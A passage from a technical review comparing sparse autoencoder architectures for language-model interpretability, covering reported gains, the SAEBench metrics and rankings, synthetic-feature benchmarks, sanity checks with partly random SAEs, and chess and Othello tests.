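so it stays as close to u as the penalty allows. Zhu and colleagues show that the activation rules of three designs are proximal operators for different penalties on non-negative lists. If R is α times the L1 norm, the operator subtracts α from every entry and zeroes what falls below, which is a shifted ReLU. If R is α times the number of non-zero entries, it is a JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2α). If R forbids more than k non-zero entries, it is TopK. An SAE encoder is then the first step of the older method, with learned weights in place of the dictionary's own.

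On this account, a plain ReLU is the limiting case in which the penalty weight goes to zero, so the rule itself enforces no sparsity. Zhu and colleagues say this is why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU. That explanation is somewhat oversimplified, because a ReLU encoder can recover the shifted version by learning a negative offset, although the offset also shrinks the activations that remain above zero.

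### Designs in public use

Many researchers never choose a design, because they download SAEs that someone else has trained. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for selected layers of the 27B model. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection for Llama-3.1-8B, follows the TopK design. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) as covering the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 combines SAEs with transcoders, which extend reconstruction from a layer's activations to the computation of a sublayer (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

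### What the family resemblance predicts

If most of the activation rules are forms of thresholding, then changing only the rule should have little effect, and changing the loss should have a larger one. Some pairs of designs come close to isolating one change. TopK and BatchTopK share a loss but use different rules. Gated and JumpReLU share an encoder but use different losses, as do BatchTopK and Matryoshka. ReLU-L1 differs from the rest in both rule and loss, so comparisons with it don't separate the effects of the two.

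Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues observed early on that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Gated training uses an L1 penalty and the other two do not, so the difference matches the loss rather than the encoder, which Gated and JumpReLU share. However, these high-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000.

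The prediction may be wrong, though, because the activation rule determines which latents fire during training, and so which ones learn from the reconstruction error on each token. Two rules that look alike in a finished SAE could still make training proceed differently, or leave different numbers of latents dead. In practice, changing the design also tends to change other things. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda complain that the JumpReLU paper compared SAEs with significantly different L0 values, because it had to use whichever runs came closest to the target L0.

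TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU should score similarly at equal L0 and width, while Matryoshka should score differently on tests that are sensitive to absorption. A TopK and a BatchTopK dictionary should share about as many latents as two TopK dictionaries trained from different seeds. A Matryoshka dictionary should contain general latents that the other architectures split up.

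## How the architectures score on language models

SAEs with closely related activation rules should get similar scores. Most of the papers that introduced the six designs nevertheless reported better reconstruction than earlier designs, but they measured their gains in different ways. A 2025 benchmark allows a clearer comparison because it used the same training settings for all the designs.

### The gains their designers reported

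The Gated SAE was the first of the newer designs. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, with equal training compute it needed about half as many active latents as a ReLU-L1 SAE to reach the same fidelity in many of the places tested. In blind ratings, people found the two designs' latents about equally interpretable.

Gao and colleagues then compared TopK with ReLU-L1, Gated and ProLU (an early relative of JumpReLU), mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They measured fidelity by reconstruction error and by downstream loss, which is how much worse the base model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation vector. With 32,768 latents and equal L0, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU-L1 and ProLU, and about the same error as Gated. With 131,072 latents, TopK beat all three on downstream loss. Its advantage over ReLU-L1 in reconstruction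 grew with the width of the dictionary. As with Gated, the absence of shrinkage accounted for only part of this advantage.

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, and SAEs with 131,000 latents at three layers. JumpReLU consistently had a lower downstream loss than Gated, and it matched or slightly outperformed TopK. Five people rated the interpretability of 405 latents from 81 SAEs and gave the three designs similar ratings. In an automated version, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then predicted its activations from the explanation. JumpReLU did slightly better than Gated on average, but scores varied much more among latents of the same design than between designs. The researchers concluded that JumpReLU is a mild improvement.

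In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2, it also beat JumpReLU on reconstruction error and downstream loss at every sparsity level. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but lower downstream loss only at k = 16, not at k = 32 or k = 64.

The Matryoshka SAE was an exception, because its designers reported that it reconstructed worse than BatchTopK. At an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, it explained 70% of the variance, against 72% for BatchTopK. The designers argued for it on other grounds, mainly that it reduced feature absorption.

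### Why these gains do not make a ranking

Together, the reconstruction results suggest that BatchTopK performs best, followed by JumpReLU, TopK, Gated and ReLU-L1. But each comparison between neighbors in this ranking comes from a different experiment.

| Design introduced | Base model | Latents | Treatment of dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | GPT-2 small | 32,768 and 131,072 | AuxK for TopK, resampling for ReLU-L1 and Gated |
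| JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | AuxK for TopK, resampling or a modified penalty for Gated, none for JumpReLU |
| BatchTopK | GPT-2 small | 3,072 to 24,576 | AuxK for TopK and BatchTopK, none for JumpReLU |
| BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | As above |

The Gated comparison held compute equal, while the TopK comparison held width equal. A Gated SAE takes more compute per latent to train than a ReLU-L1 SAE, so at equal compute it has to be narrower or train for less time. Its advantage at equal compute is therefore more impressive than the same advantage at equal width would be.

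The choice of fidelity measure can also change which architecture scores best. Reconstruction error weights each direction in proportion to its variance, whether or not the base model uses it, while downstream loss reflects only what affects the model's predictions. TopK and Gated tied on reconstruction error but differed on downstream loss, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU swapped ranks between the two measures on Gemma at the higher values of k.

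Reports conflict on which architectures have more dead latents. In Gao and colleagues' tests, ReLU-L1 and Gated SAEs had about as few dead latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer. The 90% rate they give for training without countermeasures comes from one of their own TopK SAEs, with 2 million latents and k = 32, so it isn't evidence that other designs have more dead latents than TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, however, report that the original Gated loss needs resampling to train effectively, which means giving dead latents fresh initial weights at intervals. They found few dead latents in TopK SAEs with AuxK, and few in JumpReLU SAEs without any special treatment.

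Differences in training recipes probably explain part of the conflict. Gao and colleagues resampled four times during each ReLU-L1 and Gated run on GPT-2, which may be why so few latents died. In the JumpReLU paper, weighting each latent's strength in the L1 penalty by the length of its decoder direction made resampling unnecessary for Gated SAEs too. So the number of dead latents seems to depend on the recipe at least as much as on the design. A design trained with a poor recipe is tested with fewer working latents than its nominal width suggests.

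In the TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK papers, the new design came first or tied for first on most of the fidelity tests, usually by a small margin. This could happen without bad faith, because researchers usually know best how to train their own design. Gao and colleagues did sweep the learning rate and the penalty weight for the rival designs, but these papers are still weak evidence about small differences between architectures.

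### SAEBench and its single runs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, removed many of these differences by training every design the same way. Their suite has over 200 SAEs of seven designs, the six compared here plus P-Annealing, which keeps the ReLU but gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents. They trained the SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open research model, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640.

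Every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size. Designs with a sparsity penalty could still miss their target L0.

SAEBench trains the designs with identical settings, which may suit some better than others. A design that learns slowly or works better at a different learning rate could score higher with settings chosen for it. The JumpReLU paper, for instance, trained its SAEs on 8 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as SAEBench used.

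SAEBench appears to have trained one SAE per configuration. The paper doesn't state the number of training seeds, but seven designs, three widths, six sparsity targets and two base models make 252 combinations, too many for a suite of "over 200" SAEs to include repeats. The benchmark therefore cannot show how much a score would change if the same design started from different initial weights. That variation was the central measurement of the 2019 disentanglement study, which used 50 seeds for every setting.

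The sweep over sparsity levels partly substitutes for repeating runs with different seeds. Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new design to train SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, to separate real improvements from statistical noise. A wide gap that persists across several separately trained SAEs is unlikely to come from one lucky run, but a narrow gap could still be due to chance. If two designs were equally good and their runs independent, one of them would lead at all three target levels below 100 a quarter of the time.

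### The eight metrics

The benchmark's measure of reconstruction is called loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the base model's normal next-token loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's copy replaces the activation vector, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace it. If the three losses are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is (2.7 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.98. A score of 0.98 sounds better than it is, because replacing the activation vector with zeros ruins the model's predictions, and almost any other replacement would do less damage. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but with its copies in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

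Automated interpretability uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. For each of 1,000 latents, the judge writes a description from passages that activate the latent, then predicts which of 14 new passages will activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so always predicting that a passage won't activate the latent would score about 71%.

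Sparse probing tests whether single latents match concepts people chose in advance. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a text's language or the profession of the person it describes. For each task, the test picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone.

The absorption metric uses the spelling example from the study by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues. A classifier trained on labeled tokens finds the direction in the base model that encodes a feature such as "starts with S". The metric measures how much of this direction in the SAE's output comes from latents other than the main S latents, averaged over tokens. Lower is better, so SAEBench plots one minus this number.

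RAVEL tests whether someone can change one fact in a model about an entity without changing others. It replaces the values of some latents active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the intended fact changes and how well the others stay the same. The best method tested, which does not use an SAE, reached 0.87.

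The unlearning metric measures how well an SAE can help remove knowledge from a model. The test finds latents that fire on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on ordinary text, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy on biology questions falls, and only counts edits that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training texts describe only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The test sets the latents most related to gender (20 in the main results) to zero and measures how much better the classifier recognizes professions in balanced data. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

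Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies a similar idea to several classes at once, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It removes the latents most relevant to one class and measures the damage to each class's classifier. A high score means the removal damages the intended class's classifier and has little effect on the others.

### The rankings at 65,000 latents

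Karvonen and colleagues focus on the widest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, because the differences between architectures are clearest there. The table ranks the architectures within the usual range of L0. The entry for automated interpretability comes from the Matryoshka paper, which ran the same test.

| Metric | Order of the designs |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing, ReLU-L1 |
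| Absorption | Matryoshka first, ReLU-L1 last |
| SCR | Matryoshka first, ReLU-L1 last |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka first, ReLU-L1 last |
| TPP | Matryoshka first, ReLU-L1 last |
| Sparse probing | Matryoshka first, but all scores close |
| Automated interpretability | Matryoshka level with BatchTopK, ahead of many others |
| Unlearning | ReLU-L1 comparable to the rest |

At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka ranks first on five of the eight metrics but fifth of the seven architectures on reconstruction. ReLU-L1 ranks last on five metrics. A researcher who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone, as much of the field did in 2024, would have passed over the architecture that does best on most of the other metrics. However, Matryoshka often loses its lead above an L0 of 200, and its advantage on SCR does not appear on Pythia-160M.

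Karvonen and colleagues report a 30 to 40% margin for Matryoshka on absorption and SCR. In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues give exact figures for one sparsity level, an L0 of 40, where the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. On average, Matryoshka used one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK spread the same information over three. These figures are not an independent test of the first result, because the Matryoshka paper took its comparison SAEs from the SAEBench suite and the two papers share authors.

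Sparse probing hardly separates the designs. Gao and colleagues called their own version of this test quite noisy, although it covered 61 tasks. The SAEs in SAEBench clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a classifier that uses a single entry of the activation vector. But Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 control by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with partly frozen or constrained random directions scored 0.69 on this test, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. If most of the training of the directions adds only 0.03, the choice between two trained designs cannot change the score much.

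A 2026 audit by Chanin, which Shi and colleagues summarize, recommends against using the SCR and TPP metrics. Without them, Matryoshka loses two of its five first places, but it still leads on RAVEL, which passed the audit, and on absorption, which the audit did not cover.

### Where the gaps are large

The best supported of these results is that ReLU-L1 reconstructs worse than the other architectures. This appears in the Gated paper, the TopK paper and SAEBench, on different base models and with different recipes, so one unlucky seed could not have produced it. In SAEBench, the gap persists between an L0 of 100 and 500, where most of the other designs become nearly indistinguishable. Karvonen and colleagues also cite an August 2024 report from Anthropic's interpretability team that most variants performed comparably and all did better than the standard ReLU SAE.

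P-Annealing keeps the ReLU and changes only the penalty, so it helps to show whether the activation rule or the loss causes these poor results. It still ranks near the bottom on loss recovered, just above ReLU-L1. But it beats ReLU-L1 on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, and it consistently beats Gated on absorption. Changing the loss alone can therefore improve several scores, even when reconstruction remains poor.

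The gap between Matryoshka and the other architectures on absorption rests on fewer experiments, all from closely connected groups. But the gap is very large, and the design's mathematics predicts it. Bussmann and colleagues also tested this explanation by varying the strength of the nesting. BatchTopK is a Matryoshka SAE with a single group of latents, so adding groups moves the design from BatchTopK towards Matryoshka. In these tests they trained SAEs with 65,000 latents on 200 million tokens.

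With three groups instead of the usual five, the Matryoshka SAE recovered more of the loss but did worse on absorption and SCR. With ten, it did slightly better on absorption but much worse on loss recovered and automated interpretability. Weighting each group's loss term in proportion to the number of latents it added brought downstream loss close to that of BatchTopK but worsened absorption and SCR. Given these results, a lucky seed is unlikely to explain Matryoshka's low absorption. They also make it harder to separate architecture from hyperparameters, since the size of the architecture's effect depends on its own settings.

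The drop in reconstruction is small by comparison. Matryoshka explains two points less variance than BatchTopK at an L0 of 40, but at higher L0 its downstream loss is comparable to that of the other designs. Some of the variance that only BatchTopK explains may matter little to the base model's predictions.

### Where the gaps are small

TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs score similarly. On loss recovered, SAEBench ranks BatchTopK first and Gated last among them when L0 is below 100, but all four score nearly the same when L0 is between 100 and 500. Matryoshka SAEs beat all four on metrics for absorption, concept detection and disentanglement.

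Even the ranking at low L0 is only partly stable. SAEBench puts TopK ahead of JumpReLU, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU equal or slightly better. The two studies used different base models, widths and amounts of training, and SAEBench ran each configuration only once, so the seed could also have contributed to the disagreement. BatchTopK's lead over TopK has somewhat better support, because it appears in both the BatchTopK paper and SAEBench. A plausible reason for the lead is that BatchTopK can use more latents on the tokens that need them. Gated scores below JumpReLU in both studies that compare them. The two share an encoder, so the L1 penalty on Gated's gate probably lowers its scores.

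Practical differences may matter more than the scores to someone choosing among these four. TopK and BatchTopK let users set L0 directly, and JumpReLU takes less compute to train because it avoids TopK's sorting step and Gated's second decoder pass.

The absorption tests also give some evidence about which features the dictionaries contain, because a dictionary with one latent for "starts with S" differs from one where that feature is split between three latents. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries more generally by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. If a meta-SAE can rebuild many directions from a few common parts, the latents overlap in what they represent. At a width of 36,864, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions and 42% in Matryoshka's. The gap widened with dictionary size, so the nested loss changes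 what the latents represent well beyond the features in the spelling tests. SAEBench has no comparable evidence on whether TopK, JumpReLU and Gated dictionaries differ.

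## Tests in which the true features are known

SAEBench relies on proxies, so a design's score may not reflect how well it recovers the model's features. Two kinds of experiment avoid this problem by comparing latents with a known answer. Some researchers generate artificial activation vectors from features they have chosen. Others train small models on board games, where the position on the board provides a list of things the model ought to represent.

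### How SynthSAEBench works

The largest artificial test is *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. With 21 features per dimension, the directions have to overlap, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

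To make one activation vector, the program first selects which features fire. Each feature has its own probability of firing, from 40% for the most common down to 0.05% for the rarest. The program draws a random number for every feature, and the feature fires if its number is high enough. These numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.

The program then applies a hierarchy. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which each feature has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Finally, each firing feature i gets a random strength c_i, and the vector is

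a = Σ c_i d_i + b

where d_i is the feature's direction and b is a fixed offset. About 34 features fire on an average sample.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents on these vectors, since SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Each run used 200 million samples and took 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU, which made it practical to train five seeds at every L0 they tried, from 15 to 45. They compared ReLU-L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, but not Gated or TopK. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is left of the vector. For the two designs with a sparsity penalty, a controller adjusted the penalty weight during training until L0 reached its target.

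Two measures of recovery matter most. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features by the Hungarian algorithm and averages the similarity of the pairs:

MCC = (1/4096) Σ |w_j · d_i|

where w_j is the decoder direction of latent j, scaled to length 1, and d_i is the feature paired with it. A perfect score is 1, but the practical ceiling is lower. In a follow-up post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin reports training a decoder of this width on the true feature strengths, which got only to about 0.87.

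F1 treats each latent as a detector for the true feature nearest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), so a latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. F1 mostly tests the encoder, whereas MCC tests the decoder. Absorption lowers a parent latent's recall because the latent fails to fire on some occurrences of its feature.

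### Matryoshka in first place

Decode Research's documentation for *SynthSAEBench* gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds at two values of L0. The last column is for an L0 of 25.

| Design | F1, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 20 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 ± 0.0021 | 0.860 ± 0.0016 | 0.793 ± 0.0006 | 0.746 ± 0.0021 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 ± 0.0034 | 0.824 ± 0.0041 | 0.753 ± 0.0009 | 0.743 ± 0.0015 | 0.795 |
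| BatchTopK | 0.732 ± 0.0010 | 0.818 ± 0.0011 | 0.757 ± 0.0003 | 0.753 ± 0.0007 | 0.792 |
| ReLU-L1 | 0.556 ± 0.0020 | 0.578 ± 0.0012 | 0.604 ± 0.0012 | 0.583 ± 0.0015 | 0.765 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.446 ± 0.0044 | 0.444 ± 0.0024 | 0.693 ± 0.0030 | 0.675 ± 0.0028 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka has the best F1 at both sparsity levels, although it explains less variance than three other designs. Matching pursuit has the best reconstruction but the worst F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well, so it was probably using accidental overlaps between directions.

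The seed hardly affects these scores. At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka's F1 score is 0.148 higher than BatchTopK's, a gap about 70 times the larger of their two standard deviations. JumpReLU and BatchTopK differ by 0.0001, as one would expect, since both essentially apply a threshold.

L0 has a much larger effect than the seed. Lowering L0 from 25 to 20 raises F1 by about 0.09 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU but lowers it by 0.02 for Matryoshka, so Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK shrinks from 0.148 to 0.042. With each design at the better of its two L0 settings, Matryoshka's F1 is 0.055 higher than that of the runner-up, JumpReLU. On MCC, Matryoshka falls slightly behind BatchTopK at an L0 of 20, so a researcher who had tested only that setting could have concluded that the nested loss doesn't improve the decoder.

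The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate variance shares like those in the 2019 study. Across the four main designs and these two values of L0, the design accounts for 92% of the variance in F1, L0 for 4%, their interaction for 4%, and the seed for less than 0.1%. Most of the 92% comes from the poor scores of ReLU-L1. Without it, the shares are 58% for the design, 21% for L0, 20% for the interaction and 0.2% for the seed. L0 would probably have a larger share over the whole range from 15 to 45. The seed's share concerns only average scores, and different seeds may still find different features.

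Dead latents seem to explain why Matryoshka SAEs do relatively worse at low L0. Both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs have more dead latents at an L0 of 15, but the increase is much larger in Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trace part of the problem to AuxK, which trains dead latents on the error of the whole SAE. A dead latent in the first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE needs to reduce the error left by the first 128 latents alone, which is much larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each prefix its own auxiliary loss. This reduced the number of dead latents and improved the scores, especially at low L0, and the Matryoshka figures in the table include this change. They also tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data, settling on a bandwidth and an initial threshold of 1.0.

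Matryoshka kept its lead with different correlation strengths, rarer features or a deeper hierarchy. It lost the lead only when the features' strengths varied widely, where ReLU-L1 unexpectedly had the best MCC. All of these variants kept some hierarchy, though. Two thirds of the benchmark's features belong to trees, and the nested loss was meant to handle parent and child features, so the benchmark suits Matryoshka better than a flat set of features would.

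### Matryoshka in last place

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran four designs on the same benchmark and got nearly the reverse order. They measured recovery by mean maximum cosine similarity, which is the similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, averaged over all features.

| Design | Similarity, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 |
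|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Neither paper discusses the conflict. Korznikov and colleagues treat their result as confirmation of their own earlier test. They say the run used the same hyperparameters as that test, but they don't state the width for this benchmark, the number of training samples or the number of seeds.

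The SAEs can't have had only 4,096 latents if the average similarity covers all 16,384 features. If the features were at right angles, the average could be at most 0.5, which would require each latent to have a similarity of 0.5 with a different four features. The benchmark's features overlap slightly, which raises this limit a little, but not close to TopK's 0.825. So either the SAEs were much wider or the average covers only some of the features. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 latents per dimension in their other experiments, which would mean 24,576 latents here.

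If the SAEs were that wide, the two papers measured rather different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's MCC covers the 4,096 best-matched features, which will mostly be common ones. In an average over all the features, three quarters of the weight is on features outside the 4,096 most common. An SAE that recovered a fifth of the features perfectly and matched the rest no better than chance would score about 0.32 on that average, close to the figures for BatchTopK and Matryoshka at k = 20. Both designs might therefore have learned the common features well and missed the rare ones.

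Sparsity probably also explains some of the disagreement. At k = 20, Matryoshka trails BatchTopK by only 0.013, and it also trailed slightly on MCC at that L0 in the original results. The large gap appears at k = 100, which is about three times the true L0 of 34 and more than twice the highest value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried. The separate auxiliary loss for each prefix may also matter, since Korznikov and colleagues mention nothing like it.

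None of this explains TopK's results. TopK differs from BatchTopK only in choosing latents separately for each sample, yet at k = 20 its similarity score is twice as high and its explained variance is 0.10 higher. The higher explained variance is strange, because a BatchTopK SAE with the same weights should reconstruct about as well or better. Training must therefore have left the BatchTopK SAE with a worse solution than it could have reached. This looks like a training failure, so the result may be weak evidence about what the design can represent.

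Short training is one possible explanation. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that with little compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder directions agree across seeds barely more than random directions do. For this explanation to hold, however, TopK would have to learn much faster than its close relative. The original benchmark has no TopK results to compare with, although a run would take about 20 minutes.

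An earlier test by Korznikov and colleagues found the same puzzle in a simpler setting. They placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy or correlation, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both matching the data. The features overlap far more than in SynthSAEBench, and a typical one has a neighbor at a similarity of about 0.36. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 (counting a similarity above 0.8 as a success), and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, yet each of these three explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

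Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on the number of active latents per sample leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. This is plausible for data in which about 20 features are active in each sample. They also call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified setup, because it disappeared in real language models.

### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

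The experiments on real models use a different kind of control. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that should be unable to learn the right features, and checked whether the usual metrics could tell. One version has a random decoder that never changes. Another has a random encoder that never changes, so that training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. In the third, called soft-frozen, every decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160 and three seeds:

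| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

In one run each, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the fully trained version scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not a judgment about SAEs.

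The paper's claim that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In tests on three layers of two language models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is much higher than the similarity between unrelated directions in this model, which is typically about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature has almost no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction, which rules out close matches but not partial ones. The encoder is also free to learn, and sparse probing depends only on which latents fire. Tightening the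 limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with a feature at right angles to the starting point, lowered sparse probing to 0.637 and RAVEL to 0.681, so the problem with the metrics is weaker under the stricter control but remains.

SAEs may capture a concept with a group of latents even if no single latent does. Korznikov and colleagues tested this defense by giving the classifier five latents instead of one. The trained SAEs beat the best random version by 3 to 8%, which the team considers small. No one seems to have published a reply devoted to the paper, and Shi and colleagues accept its main result in their survey.

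The same experiments include a small comparison of two architectures on real models, with repeated seeds. Fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same explained variance to three decimals at all three layers. Their sparse probing scores differed by 0.007 to 0.032, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.026 to 0.039. The choice between these two architectures therefore mattered no more than the seed.

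### Chess and Othello

Board games lie between artificial vectors and language. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about one such test, complains that researchers mostly compared SAEs by looking at the inputs that activated some latents and giving a gut reaction. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) instead trained over 500 SAEs on each of two small models, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts Othello moves. The models see only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that they track the board internally.

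The researchers listed properties that a good SAE should find, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 properties of this kind (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), and Othello has 128. For chess they added some strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. The first metric, coverage, is the average over all properties of the best F1 score that any latent achieves. The second, board reconstruction, finds latents that indicate a property with a precision of at least 0.95 in 1,000 games, then uses those latents to predict the positions in 1,000 other games.

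The study introduced P-Annealing and tested ReLU-L1 and Gated SAEs with and without it. ReLU SAEs trained with P-Annealing did better than ordinary ReLU-L1 SAEs and about as well as Gated ones. Changing only the loss was therefore enough to roughly match a design with a different encoder.

Bussmann and colleagues found no significant difference on either metric between Matryoshka and ReLU-L1, P-Annealing, Gated or TopK. The results were similar up to an L0 of about 150, where every design had its best scores. Above that, Matryoshka got worse. The chess model's activation vectors have only 512 entries, so an L0 of 150 is hardly sparse. The result is fairly credible because it doesn't favor the researchers' own design. Matryoshka probably showed no advantage because most of the listed properties are not parents and children of each other. A knight on f3 rules out a bishop on f3 but doesn't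 imply any other item on the list, so there is little absorption for the nested loss to prevent.

A different task on the Othello model does separate some designs. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) tries to detect illegal moves from how far the model's activations jump between one move and the next. The score is the probability that a random illegal move ranks above a random legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The raw activations scored about 0.68. Gated scored highest of the eight SAE designs tested, at about 0.75, and only some of the others beat the raw activations. The eight did not include Matryoshka or JumpReLU. The task measures how useful the latents are for one purpose, and a design could do well on it without recovering individual features.

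### Limits of synthetic data

SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction and that features add together. Real models may also contain features that no single direction captures, and the benchmark doesn't test how well a design handles those. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, so they had to guess these settings. They argue that the benchmark is useful as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work when they don't. Chanin later used SAEs trained on the same data to check how closely benchmark scores follow recovery of the true features.

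The benchmark's five seeds also all use the same synthetic features, so the small spread between them does not include any variation that would come from drawing a new set of features with the same general properties.

A single fixed test is easy to overfit as well. In the follow-up post, Chanin had Anthropic's Claude improve the best SAE on SynthSAEBench, mostly on its own. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about what a classifier trained on the true labels achieves, and MCC to 0.84. The changes included starting with a higher k and lowering it during training, sorting latents by how often they fire before applying the nested loss, and adding a second, corrective step to the encoder. Together, they raised F1 by more than the 0.055 gap between Matryoshka and JumpReLU when each uses its better L0. Some of the changes affect training and others the architecture, and the post doesn't give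 separate figures for the two kinds.

Chanin suspects that part of the gain comes from tuning to this set of features. On language models, the corrective step seemed to break the SAE at the strength that had worked best on synthetic data. At lower strengths, the noise in SAEBench made any effect hard to see. Testing one such change properly on a language model can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

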